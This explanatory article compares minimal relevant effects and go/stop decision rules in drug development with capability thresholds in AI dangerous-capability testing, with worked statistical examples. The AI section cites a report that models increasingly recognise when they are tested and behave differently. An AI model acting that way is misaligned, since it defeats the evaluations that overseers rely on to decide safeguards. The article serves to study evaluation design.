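# Minimal relevant effects in drug trials and thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities

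## What is the difference between an effect that can be detected and one that matters?

The *minimal relevant effect* of a treatment is the smallest true effect that would matter for a decision about it. Drug developers try to set this number before a trial begins, because a trial can show convincingly that a drug works but that its effect is too small to justify continuing with it. Companies that build advanced AI models now make similar decisions. They test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and the results help determine which safeguards the model needs before release. The statistics are much the same in both fields, but AI developers, unlike drug developers, hope not to find an effect.

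### Trials and gates

A drug passes through several rounds of trials in people. The figures below come from *Step 3*, a guide by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Safety and dose | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Efficacy and side effects | About 33% |
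| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Whether the drug benefits a given population; rarer side effects | About 25–30% |
| 4 | Several thousand patients | Not stated | Safety after approval | Not applicable |

Multiplied together, these shares imply that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Abellan, Bonnet and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation and practical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development*, cite a slightly higher figure, with 9.6% of phase 1 candidates reaching approval between 2006 and 2015.

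A *gate* is a point between two phases where a result determines what may happen next, by a rule written beforehand. Abellan and colleagues, most of whom work for drug companies, describe such a rule as a set of criteria that maps a study's possible results to decisions to continue or stop. They think developers put a lot of effort into designing studies and less into this mapping. For a long time, the rule was simply to continue if the result was statistically significant.

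### Two invented painkillers

Suppose patients rate their pain from 0 to 100, and their ratings have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 30 points. Doctors and patients agree that a drop of less than 5 points is not worth a daily pill, so the minimal relevant effect is 5 points. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a dummy pill. The *treatment effect* is how much the drug changes average pain. Researchers estimate it from the difference in average pain between the two groups at the end of the trial.

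Another batch of patients would have given a somewhat different estimate. The *standard error* measures how far the estimate would typically move from one repeat of the trial to the next. With *n* patients in each group,

standard error = 30 × √(2/*n*),

so four times as many patients halve it. Going about two standard errors (1.96, to be exact) either side of the estimate gives a 95% *confidence interval*, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed, if the drug did nothing and every other assumption of the analysis held. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which happens when the 95% interval excludes zero.

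People often misread p-values and confidence intervals. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common mistakes, including the belief that a particular 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect. The 95% is how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect over many valid studies. It is also a mistake to read a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that the drug does nothing.

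Company A tests its drug on 20,000 patients per group, which gives a standard error of 0.3. The drug lowers pain by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.6 and a p-value of about 0.0009. Company B can afford only 50 patients per group, which gives a standard error of 6. Its drug lowers pain by 10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 22 and a p-value of about 0.10. If statistical significance is the only criterion for continuing development, Company A continues and Company B stops, even though B's estimated effect is ten times as large.

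That is backwards, or at least wrong for A. A's whole interval lies below 5 points, so the trial has ruled out an effect worth having. B's interval runs from slight harm to a very large benefit, so the sensible response would be a bigger trial.

A *false positive* is a significant result from a drug that does nothing, and a *false negative* is a failure to find an effect that exists. The usual cut-off limits false positives to 5 in 100 when there is no effect. The chance of a false negative depends on the size of the trial. If B's drug lowers pain by 10 points, a trial with 50 patients per group will reach significance in only about 38 repeats out of 100. That percentage is the trial's *power*. *DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018) notes that planners normally aim for 80% or 90% power, and that halving the difference to be detected quadruples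 the number of patients needed. For these painkillers, a trial with 90% power needs about 760 patients per group to detect a 5-point difference and about 19,000 to detect a 1-point difference.

A *detectable effect* is one that a particular study can distinguish from zero, which depends heavily on the study's budget. Recruiting more patients can make a smaller effect detectable, but whether that effect matters still depends on the patients and the alternatives they have.

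Results that miss significance need the same care. Tanboga (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial*, compares hypothetical trials in which the smallest benefit worth having is a 20% cut in the rate of a bad event. One trial, with 400 patients, finds a 22% cut, with a confidence interval from a 48% cut to an 18% increase. Another, with 8,000 patients, finds a 5% cut, with an interval from a 13% cut to a 4% increase. Most papers would report "no significant difference" for both, but only the larger trial rules out a worthwhile benefit. Tanboga also cites a 1978 review of 71 supposedly negative trials, only 6% of which had at least 90% power to detect a 25% improvement.

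People with professional training still confuse statistical significance with importance. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 surveys of students, researchers and practitioners. In one, about a third of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students believed that a statistically significant effect must also be clinically significant. In another, 35% of 418 Spanish academic psychologists made much the same mistake. Showing a confidence interval helps somewhat. Among Australian students, 39% read a non-significant result as "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

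### The smallest effect worth having

The idea of a minimal relevant effect came into medicine through questionnaires, where it wasn't obvious whether a four-point change on a quality-of-life scale was a meaningful improvement. *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments* (Flood, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard definition to a 1989 paper by Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt. Under that definition, patients must perceive the difference as beneficial, and it must be enough to change their treatment, provided side effects and cost do not rule that out. The threshold was therefore tied to a treatment decision from the start. Flood and colleagues counted 39 terms for the idea in 318 research articles, of which "minimal clinically important difference" was the most common. Drug developers also write of a "minimum value" or a "lower reference value".

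A measuring instrument can be too coarse to detect a change that matters, just as it can be fine enough to detect changes that don't. *Score interpretation thresholds* (2026), a study of a questionnaire for people with thyroid cancer, distinguishes the smallest change that patients find important from the smallest change that exceeds measurement error. A change in a patient's score can exceed either threshold without exceeding the other. Some of the questionnaire's scales use a single question with four possible answers, so the smallest possible change in one patient's score is 33 points out of 100.

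Abellan and colleagues argue that a significant effect does not support continuing a drug's development if the effect is too small to be clinically or commercially relevant. In their example of a drug for Alzheimer's disease, the smallest relevant effect is 2 points on a cognition test, so a reliable effect of half a point would not justify continuing.

### Testing AI models for danger

A *capability evaluation* tests whether, or how well, an AI model can do something dangerous. Many use fixed sets of questions or simulated tasks that are marked automatically. In others, known as red-teaming, a team of experts probes the model and adapts its attack as it goes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by more than 100 experts, says that companies and governments base highly consequential decisions about model releases partly on such tests. It also warns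 that the tests vary considerably in quality, and that models increasingly identify when they are being tested and behave differently.

A high score on a set of biology questions does not show how much the model would help a person in a laboratory. To find out, researchers measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than without it. If 1 novice in 100 succeeds with the internet alone and 2 in 100 succeed with the model as well, the uplift is one percentage point when reported as a difference, or a doubling when reported as a ratio. The best way to measure uplift is to assign people at random to have the model or not, as in a drug trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a large trial of this kind on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers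 invited more than 7,000 people and ended with 527 usable teams. That total is on the scale of a phase 3 trial, but the teams were divided among four kinds of weapon and three experimental groups. An even split would put about 44 teams in each cell, slightly fewer than the patients in each of Company B's groups.

The word "uplift" refers to a treatment effect but presumes that the effect is positive. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects to the word because access to AI may also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the AI gave volunteers invented details about the equipment, which left them badly confused. The paper favors measuring success at many points along a procedure over asking once whether uplift occurred.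 That is good advice for understanding how people use a model, but whoever decides whether to release it still needs a yes-or-no answer.

AI developers turn such results into decisions through *safety frameworks*, documents that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and most frameworks remain voluntary. A company might promise, for instance, that if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction, the company will tighten its security, restrict what the model does for users and monitor the model's use in real time. The level of ability that triggers these safeguards is the *capability threshold*. Companies mostly describe it in words and, unlike the aviation and nuclear industries, seldom put an explicit number on the risk.

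### Wanted effects and feared ones

A capability threshold works in the opposite direction from the threshold in a drug efficacy trial. A drug can continue when the trial shows a hoped-for benefit above the threshold. Capability evaluations test for something dangerous, so a result above the threshold triggers safeguards, and the model goes ahead as planned when the testers find little.

The consequences of false positives and false negatives are therefore reversed between the two fields. In a phase 2 trial, a false positive sends a useless drug into an expensive phase 3, and a false negative loses patients a useful drug. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a false positive leads to unnecessary safeguards on a harmless model, while a false negative leads to the release of a model without protection against a dangerous ability it has.

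Drug companies and AI developers also have different incentives. A small, careless efficacy trial mostly hurts the company that runs it, because it is likely to miss a good drug's benefit. A small, careless capability evaluation also tends to find nothing, but a developer in a hurry would welcome that result.

Practices that count as rigorous in medicine can therefore make dangerous AI capabilities easier to miss. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 for new claims about the effects of AI, on the ground that false positives set bad precedents in a young field. This is prudent for a claim that AI makes office workers faster. In Company B's trial, however, it would reduce the chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points from 38% to about 13%. If those points measured skill at a harmful task,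 evaluators would miss the danger more often under the stricter threshold. The guidelines also recommend reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals, which would at least show the uncertainty.

*Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) explains that an *equivalence test* reverses the usual roles of the hypotheses. The researcher starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter, and needs strong evidence to conclude that it is not. This shifts the *burden of proof*, so the assumption stands if the evidence is inconclusive. Some AI developers have shifted the burden in the same way. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

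Reversing the burden deals with results like Company B's, where the interval is wide and the effect might be large, but not with results like Company A's. Suppose a precise trial finds that a model raises novices' scores on a dangerous laboratory task by 1 point in 100, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.6, and that the threshold is 5. The uplift is real, and the trial has ruled out anything near the threshold. A drug developer with such a result would stop developing the drug and lose little. An AI developer who applied the same minimum would release the model without the extra safeguards, even though the model may have helped a few people a great deal while raising the average only slightly. Should a model be released without those safeguards when its dangerous uplift is detectable but small?

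## How does a go/no-go rule in drug development work?

To deal with small but real effects, drug developers write a *go/stop rule* for each gate. Its possible decisions are go (start the next phase), stop (end development) and, in most modern versions, consider (look at other evidence before deciding). Statisticians have proposed several such rules. They differ most in how they treat drugs like Company A's, which work but hardly help.

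The Alzheimer's example from Abellan and colleagues illustrates all of them. It is a phase 2 trial in mild to moderate disease, with 80 patients in each group. The outcome is the change over 24 weeks in scores on ADAS-Cog, a cognition test. The minimal relevant effect, *M*, is 2 points, as before, though justifying that number is a separate problem. The *target value*, *T*, is 3 points, which would be a substantial improvement on standard care. The paper's results imply that patients' scores have a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the standard error of the estimated effect is 6 × √(2/80), or about 0.95.

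### Significance, relevance or both

The oldest rule relies on statistical significance alone. A one-sided test at the 2.5% level checks only for benefit and passes a drug with no effect 2.5% of the time. The estimate must exceed 1.96 standard errors, which is 1.86 points with 80 patients per group, close to *M*. With 800 per group, the standard error shrinks to 0.30 and an estimate of 0.59 points is enough. Abellan and colleagues think this rule may suit confirmatory trials, but they doubt its value in earlier phases, when developers are still learning about the drug.

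An obvious repair is to compare the effect with *M* instead of zero:

- go if the company is at least X% confident that the true effect is above *M*;
- stop if it is at least Y% confident that the true effect is below *M*;
- otherwise, consider.

"Confident" usually has a Bayesian meaning here. A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the effect before the trial, and updates it with the data. The result is a probability that the true effect exceeds 2 points, which is what people often wrongly read into a confidence interval. Abellan and colleagues use a prior that carries almost no information. In that case the arithmetic is simple, and the company goes if

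estimate > *M* + *z* × standard error,

where *z* is 0.52 for 70% confidence, 1.28 for 90% and 1.96 for 97.5%.

Suppose the company requires 70% confidence to go and 90% to stop. It then goes if the estimated effect is above 2.50 points and stops if it is below 0.78, which leaves a wide gap. For a drug with a true effect of exactly 2 points, the estimate would fall in the gap 60% of the time.

With a stricter standard than 70% confidence, the company would need a larger trial to avoid rejecting useful drugs. If it required 97.5% confidence that the effect exceeds 2 points, the estimate would have to reach 3.86 points, and a drug with a true effect of 3 points would pass only 18% of the time. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 760 patients per group, which is the size of a phase 3 trial.

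Other rules keep the significance test and add a requirement about the size of the effect. Abellan and colleagues describe one that Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2014. The company goes if the result is significant and the company is X% confident that the effect exceeds *M*. It stops if neither condition holds, and considers if only one does.

*Beyond p-values* (Roychoudhury, Scheuer and Neuenschwander, 2016) uses a simpler test of relevance. Its *dual-criterion design* requires both a significant result and an estimate that reaches a *decision value*, the smallest estimate that clinicians would accept as grounds for continuing. A result that meets only one criterion is inconclusive, as Company A's and Company B's were.

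The two criteria coincide at one particular trial size. For two equal groups, an estimate exactly at the decision value *D* is just significant when

patients per group = 2 × (standard deviation)² × *z*² / *D*².

With a decision value of 2 points and a 2.5% significance level, the Alzheimer's trial would need 70 patients per group. Roychoudhury and colleagues treat this as the minimum size for a dual-criterion trial.

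A trial of a lung cancer drug used this design. On standard treatment, patients typically went about five months before their disease worsened or they died. Experts wanted the drug to add at least two months. That corresponds to a *hazard ratio* of about 0.7, meaning that these events happen at 70% of the rate on standard treatment. The decision would be a go if the estimated hazard ratio was 0.70 or lower and the one-sided p-value was at most 0.1. The formula required at least 52 events, and the team planned for 70, from about 200 patients. With 70 events, a drug with no effect would get a go 7% of the time, a drug with a true hazard ratio of 0.7 would get one 50% of the time, and a drug with a true hazard ratio of 0.5 would get one 92% of the time.

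If a drug's true effect equals the decision value, the chance of a go is about 50% however many patients take part, because the estimate is about as likely to fall above that value as below it. Some reviewers mistakenly took the 50% as a sign that such trials are too small. Extra patients raise the chance of a go for drugs whose true effect is above the decision value and lower it for drugs whose true effect is below it. It is also a mistake to reuse the effect that a conventional trial was designed to detect as the decision value. In a trial with 80% power to detect a one-third cut in the hazard, the result is significant at an estimated cut of about 25%. If the company requires an estimated cut of one third, the power falls to 50%.

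Fisch's rule and the dual-criterion design both require a relevant effect, but they define relevance differently. In the Alzheimer's trial, Fisch's rule would require 70% confidence that the true effect exceeds 2 points, which takes an estimate of at least 2.50. The dual-criterion design, with a decision value of 2, would require an estimate of at least 2.00. Senn (2025), in *Relevant significance?*, warns people who find statistical significance slippery that clinical relevance is even worse.

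### A minimum and a target

In 2007, Lalonde and colleagues proposed a go/no-go rule with two reference values for a drug's effect, and Frewer and colleagues adapted it in 2016. The lower value is the minimal relevant effect. *A Comprehensive Toolbox to Facilitate Quantitative Decision Science in Drug Development* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) reports that some developers call it the "dignity line". The upper value is the target value, an effect that might make the drug the treatment of choice. The company continues development if it is confident that the effect exceeds the minimum, and stops if it is confident that the effect falls short of the target.

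Abellan and colleagues apply this rule to the Alzheimer's trial, with 70% confidence for go and 90% for stop. The cut-offs are

go above 2 + 0.52 × 0.95 = 2.50 points,

stop below 3 − 1.28 × 0.95 = 1.78 points.

Estimates between 1.78 and 2.50 meet neither the go condition nor the stop condition, so the company considers the decision further. Measuring the stop condition from the target effect instead of the minimum effect raises the stop cut-off from 0.78 to 1.78, which narrows this undecided range by more than half.

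The *operating characteristics* of a rule are the chances of each decision for each possible true effect. We calculate them by assuming a true effect, letting the estimate vary around it with a standard error of 0.95, and working out how often the estimate lands in each zone.

| True effect | Go | Consider | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.4% | 2.6% | 97.0% |
| 1 point | 5.7% | 14.7% | 79.6% |
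| 2 points (minimum) | 30.0% | 29.0% | 41.0% |
| 3 points (target) | 70.2% | 19.8% | 10.0% |

Two of these numbers follow from the confidence levels. If the company goes ahead when it is at least 70% confident that the effect exceeds 2 points, a drug with an effect of exactly 2 gets a go 30% of the time. If it stops when it is at least 90% confident that the effect is below 3, it wrongly stops a 3-point drug 10% of the time. A drug that barely reaches the minimum is more likely to be stopped than to get a go, so the rule favors drugs that exceed the minimum by some margin.

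Stricter confidence levels reduce both kinds of mistake but leave more trials undecided. If go and stop decisions both required 95% confidence, a drug that meets the target would land in the consider zone about two thirds of the time.

*Decision Making in Early Clinical Development* (Frewer, 2018) explains how the drug company AstraZeneca limits this problem. The company normally accepts a 20% risk of a go for a drug at the minimum and a 10% risk of a stop for a drug at the target. It also calculates the chance of a consider decision at each value, and regards 30% or more as unacceptable. The Alzheimer's trial would be too small by that standard. A 20% risk of a false go raises the go cut-off to 2.80 points, and the chance of a consider decision becomes 39% at the minimum and 32% at the target. Meeting AstraZeneca's limits would require about 120 patients per group.

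A team can therefore use the decision rule to set the size of the trial, without a conventional power calculation. Frewer gives tables for trials that have no control group and measure the share of patients who respond. With a minimum of 25% and a target of 40%, a team needs 24 patients to keep the consider zone to about 30%, and 53 to eliminate it. Because each patient either responds or doesn't, the chances change in jumps as patients are added. In another example, a drug at the target has a 76% chance of a go with 15 patients but only 59.5% with 16.

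When a result falls in the consider zone, the team can look at a secondary outcome or at data on a competitor's similar drug. The decision may also depend on the rest of the company's portfolio. A company short of money may drop the drugs in the consider zone and concentrate on the clear successes, while a company with few other candidates may keep them. AstraZeneca introduced the framework in 2013. Its governance committees approve each team's criteria before the trial, when they decide whether to fund the trial.

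A company can also apply the rule partway through a trial. In one of Frewer's cancer examples, the team looks at the results after 87 events and stops if the drug has cut the hazard by 10% or less. This ends the trial early for 69% of useless drugs, but the overall chance of stopping a drug whose true effect equals the target rises from 10% to 15%.

### When both conditions hold

A precise trial can meet both the go and stop conditions, because the company can be confident that the drug's effect is above the minimum but below the target. In the Alzheimer's example, the consider zone disappears at about 235 patients per group, and the go and stop zones overlap in larger trials.

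Lalonde and Frewer both choose to stop in this case. Abellan and colleagues say a team could reasonably choose to go if it cares more about exceeding the minimum than about missing the target. A team could also think it over, and Abellan and colleagues advise calling this result "intermediate" rather than "consider". The company doesn't know enough about the effect when neither condition holds. If both hold, it knows the effect fairly well but has to decide whether a mediocre drug is worth developing, and more data on the same outcome won't settle that.

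Suppose the Alzheimer's drug really improves scores by 1 point, half the minimal relevant effect, and the company enlarges the trial to 800 patients per group. The table gives each rule's cut-offs for a 2.5% one-sided test, a decision value of 2 points and, where a rule needs them, confidence levels of 70% for go and 90% for stop.

| Rule | 80 per group: go above | 80 per group: stop below | 800 per group: go above | 800 per group: stop below |
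|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significance alone | 1.86 | 1.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Confidence about the minimum alone | 2.50 | 0.78 | 2.16 | 1.62 |
| Significance and confidence (Fisch) | 2.50 | 1.86 | 2.16 | 0.59 |
| Dual-criterion design | 2.00 | 1.86 | 2.00 | 0.59 |
| Minimum and target | 2.50 | 1.78 | 2.62 | 2.62 |

The oldest rule gives a go whenever the result is significant, and the chance of that rises from 18% in the small trial to about 91% in the large one. Under the rule with a minimum and a target, the chance of a go falls from 6% to well under one in a million. Even if a tie didn't mean stop, it would be only about 6 in 100,000.

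Fisch's rule and the dual-criterion design also prevent a go, but they don't lead to a stop. The result is significant but too small, so it meets one of the two criteria, and the verdict is "consider" or "inconclusive" about 91% of the time. Those are odd labels for a trial that has measured the effect precisely and found it too small. To stop such a drug reliably after a large trial, a rule needs a condition that the company can meet by showing that the effect is small, rather than by failing to show any effect.

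The convention that a tie means stop can also rule out useful drugs. With 800 patients per group, the company goes ahead only if the observed effect is above 2.62 points, so it would stop developing a drug with a true effect of 2.5 points about 65% of the time, even though that effect is comfortably above the minimum. In large trials, the target effectively becomes the threshold for going ahead. A company that would want a 2.5-point drug should therefore choose a different response to a tie, or a lower target.

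### Newer designs with three outcomes

Later work has mostly refined the middle zone. *BOP2-DC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2021) requires a high probability that the drug beats a reference value, such as the effect of an older treatment, and a moderate probability that it reaches a clinically meaningful value. A drug that meets only one of these requirements falls in the middle zone, where the company considers whether to continue. The required probabilities start low and rise as patients accumulate, so a few unlucky early results are less likely to end the trial. Software searches for the settings that give an effective drug the best chance of a go while limiting how often an ineffective drug gets one. Wei and colleagues built a tool that handles 18 combinations of criteria. Users can choose whether high or low numbers count as good, so they can apply the same rules to side effects.

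*Three-Outcome Dual-Criterion Randomized Phase II Clinical Trial Design* (Wang, Chi and Lin, 2025) uses the middle zone to make trials smaller. Suppose 10% of patients respond to standard treatment and the company hopes that 30% will respond to its drug. The design then needs only 28 patients, 14 in each group. The company goes if the drug group has at least three responders and more responders than the control group. It stops if the drug group has no more responders than the control group. If the drug group has more responders than the control group but fewer than three, the result is inconclusive. A drug with the hoped-for 30% response rate gets a go about 80% of the time, and a drug no better than standard treatment gets one 14% of the time.

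Across 20 scenarios with error rates of up to 20%, the design needed 27% to 52% fewer patients than a conventional trial. Wang and colleagues also replanned a real trial in rhabdomyosarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, and reduced it from 128 patients to 102. An earlier design with two outcomes also needed 102 patients but had a higher chance of wrongly rejecting a good drug (5% instead of 2%).

These trials need fewer patients partly because they postpone decisions. A lead of one patient is very weak evidence, and a useless drug in the 28-patient trial has a 23% chance of an inconclusive result. In one of the scenarios with stricter error limits, where the response rates are 50% and 70%, that chance is 46%, so the trial would fail AstraZeneca's 30% test. A company running this trial would need fewer patients in phase 2 but would have to find another way to decide about almost half of its useless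 drugs.

### The chance of success before the trial

Operating characteristics depend on a true effect that nobody knows. To estimate the overall chance of a go, a company can take a prior for the effect and average the chance of a go over it. Statisticians call this average *assurance*. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, then

assurance = Φ((*m* − go cut-off) / √(*s*² + standard error²)),

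where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

Abellan and colleagues use a prior with a mean of 3.2 points for the Alzheimer's drug, and their results imply a standard deviation of about 2.8. The assurance is 59.4%, with a 31.6% chance of stop and a 9% chance of consider. If the company assumed that the true effect was 3.2 points, it would calculate a 77% chance of a go. The assurance is lower because it accounts for the possibility that the drug is much worse than expected. About a third of the prior lies below 2 points, so many of the stops would be correct.

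Assurance is only as reliable as the prior used to calculate it. An optimistic team will calculate a high assurance, and a very vague prior pushes assurance toward 50% regardless of the drug. Abellan and colleagues therefore doubt that any general cut-off for funding exists. A company might want high assurance in a well-understood disease with many competitors, and accept lower assurance where patients have no good treatment.

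The same method can base the decision after phase 2 on the predicted chance of success in phase 3. In a variant of the example, phase 3 succeeds if the result is significant and the company is more than 80% confident that the effect exceeds 2 points. At the end of phase 2, the company proceeds if the predicted chance of that success is above 70% and stops if it is below 30%. The chance of success in phase 3 is 62.8% before phase 2 and 91.4% among drugs that pass phase 2. The difference is one measure of the phase 2 trial's value. To use this method, the team needs at least a rough design for phase 3 before phase 2 begins.

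### How high should the bar be?

All these rules take the confidence levels as given, and companies have tended to choose those levels by habit. Beckman had worked at several drug companies and noticed that some ran very small phase 2 trials to save money, while others preferred large, rigorous ones. Development teams followed their managers' preferences. He and Chen set out to calculate the best choice instead.

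Their measure is the number of useful drugs found per patient. Beckman and He (2016), in *Maximizing the Efficiency of Proof of Concept Studies*, give the formula:

efficiency = *p*(1 − β) / (λ + *p*(1 − β) + (1 − *p*)α).

Here *p* is the probability that the drug has a worthwhile effect, α is the chance that a useless drug passes, β is the chance that a useful one fails, and λ is the size of the phase 2 trial divided by the size of the phase 3 trial. The numerator counts useful drugs that pass. The denominator adds the size of the phase 2 trial to the size of the phase 3 trials that follow, including those of useless drugs.

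Suppose a company has two promising drugs, each with a 30% chance of being useful, and can enroll 120 patients in phase 2. A phase 3 trial requires 600 patients. In phase 2, the company could test one drug on all 120 patients, with β at 20%, or both drugs on 60 patients each, with β at 40%. If α is 5%, the single trial leads to about 1,190 patients being used across both phases for every useful drug found, compared with 1,050 for the two smaller trials. Beckman and He report lower totals, 984 and 872, but the reduction is almost the same, at 11%. In their wider range of cases, it runs from 10% to 30%.

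Small trials do better because they leave the company money to test more drugs. If the money runs out, a good drug may never be tested, a loss that the usual error rates leave out and that Beckman and He call a type III error. Managers also have a personal reason to set the threshold for a go decision too high. Beckman and He say that a failed phase 3 trial is highly visible and can damage careers, while hardly anyone notices a good drug that a company dropped or never tried.

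They also put the recommendation in a form that ethics boards accept more easily, which is to give the trial 80% power for an effect 50% larger than the minimum. In the Alzheimer's example, that effect is the 3-point target. With α between 5% and 10%, the trial would need only 36 to 50 patients per group, and the company would go at an estimate of 1.8 to 2.0 points, well below the target and below the 2.50 that Abellan and colleagues require. A 3-point drug would pass 80% of the time, compared with 70% under Abellan and colleagues' rule, but a useless drug would pass 5% to 10% of the time, compared with 0.4%.

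Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on what a go decision starts, which here is a phase 3 trial. *Do strict decision criteria hamper productivity in the pharmaceutical industry?* (2021) uses simulations that include development costs, delays, patents and sales. Lenient rules nearly always maximize expected profit, but the company would need almost unlimited money to run all the phase 3 trials that follow. If the aim is instead to maximize the return on each dollar, the best threshold depends on the prior, which describes how effects are assumed to vary between drugs. It is about half the hoped-for effect if a drug either works as hoped or does nothing, and close to the full hoped-for effect if effects vary continuously. The case for a low threshold is therefore weaker than the expected-profit results suggest, because no company has unlimited money and few know which prior is right.

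How strict the rule should be also depends on the cost of phase 3 and the drug's expected sales. In the same simulations, phase 3 costs about $260 million. If peak sales would be only $200 million a year, even a company that maximizes expected profit should be stricter. Some researchers recommend letting far more than 5% of useless drugs through phase 2, but Beckman and He reject this because it would cause many more phase 3 trials to fail. They accept that it could make sense if phase 3 became much cheaper.

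Abellan and colleagues likewise let the acceptable error rates vary with the decision. They would tolerate more false goes where patients badly need a treatment, and fewer where competitors are strong or the next step is a large phase 3 programme. A company can make these adjustments without changing the minimal relevant effect. In the Alzheimer's trial, it might go at 60% confidence that the effect exceeds 2 points if the next step is cheap, but require 90% if it is very expensive. This would raise the cut-off from 2.24 to 3.22 points.

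## Where does the minimal relevant effect come from?

The 2-point minimum in the Alzheimer's example came from the company's description of what its drug would have to achieve. Early in development, according to Abellan and colleagues, teams base such numbers on the biology of the disease. Later they can also use doctors' experience, rival drugs and the views of patient organizations, but they always need judgment. Researchers have developed more formal methods, which often give different values for the same scale.

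### Asking patients what they noticed

The *anchor method* links scores on a scale to something people already understand, usually the patient's own judgment. Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt (1989), in *Measurement of health status*, applied it to questionnaires about breathlessness, fatigue and emotional function in people with chronic heart and lung disease. They compared changes in patients' scores with overall ratings of how much the patients had changed. In three studies, the smallest important difference was about 0.5 points per question on a seven-point scale.

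In an invented example of the calculation, a hundred patients fill in a fatigue questionnaire, scored from 0 to 60, before treatment and again two months later. At the second visit, they also say how they feel compared with before treatment.

| Patient's verdict | Patients | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 15 | −5 points |
| About the same | 30 | 2 points |
| A little better | 35 | 8 points |
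| Much better | 20 | 20 points |

The patients who felt a little better improved by 8 points on average, so 8 is one estimate of the smallest change that matters. But scores also improved by 2 points among patients who noticed no difference, and subtracting those gives an estimate of 6. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) instead defines the smallest change that matters as the one at which a patient has a 50% chance of feeling better, given how severe the symptoms were at the start.

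All these versions rely on patients remembering how they felt two months ago. *Assessing the minimal important difference in symptoms* describes an alternative in which people with lung disease compare themselves with other patients. The minimal relevant effect also depends on how ill people are to begin with. *How much change is enough?*, a study of depression in British primary care, found that the minimum on three questionnaires was a change of roughly 20% for patients with moderate or severe symptoms, and a larger percentage for those with mild symptoms.

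A change that patients notice may still be too small for them to care about. Some specialists whom Flood and colleagues quote would drop the word "minimal" for this reason.

### Using the spread of scores

*Distribution methods* ignore the patients' verdicts and use the statistics of the scores themselves. *The anchor design of anchor-based method*, a systematic review, gives two common choices. One is half a standard deviation. The other is the standard error of measurement, the typical error in one patient's score:

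standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability).

Reliability ranges from 0, when a questionnaire's scores reflect only measurement error, to 1, when they contain none. If the fatigue scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.84, the distribution rules give thresholds of 5 points (half a standard deviation) and 4 points (the standard error of measurement). The anchor method gave 8. A drug that improved fatigue by 6 points would meet both distribution thresholds but not the anchor threshold.

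Distribution methods also give different answers for different groups of patients. If the researchers had recruited only people with severe fatigue, the standard deviation might have been 6, and half of that is 3, but nobody's idea of a worthwhile improvement would have changed. Turner, Schunemann and colleagues (2010) reached the conclusion in their title, *The minimal detectable change cannot reliably replace the minimal important difference*, after comparing the two approaches on four instruments for lung disease, hay fever and bowel disease.

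The DELTA2 guidance by Cook and colleagues advises against distribution methods altogether. It covers seven ways to choose a trial's *target difference*, the effect the trial is designed to detect, and distinguishes between important and realistic differences. A 10-point improvement in fatigue would matter, but there is little point in designing a trial to detect it if similar drugs have never improved fatigue by more than 4 points.

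The guidance recommends using anchors and the opinions of patients or professionals to find out what difference is important. To find out what difference is realistic, it recommends opinions and reviews of earlier evidence, because pilot trials are usually too small to help. Many researchers instead divide the difference by the standard deviation and call a result of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cook and colleagues regard relying on this method alone as a last resort.

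They also observe that many trials seem to choose their target difference for convenience or to fit the research budget. Even a well-justified target difference may be larger than the minimum, because researchers may choose a larger effect if it is realistic or if doctors would need to see one that large before changing their practice. So a reader can't assume that the effect a trial was designed to detect is the smallest that anyone would want.

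### Adding the costs

The 1989 definition sets aside troublesome side effects and excessive cost, but people deciding whether to use a drug have to consider both. *Health-economic methods* account for the price. Suppose the fatigue drug costs $2,000 a year and a health service will pay up to $50,000 for an extra year of life in full health. The drug must then add at least 0.04 of such a year for every year of treatment. If each point of improvement on the fatigue scale adds 0.005, the minimal relevant effect is 8 points. If the company halves the price, the minimum falls to 4 points.

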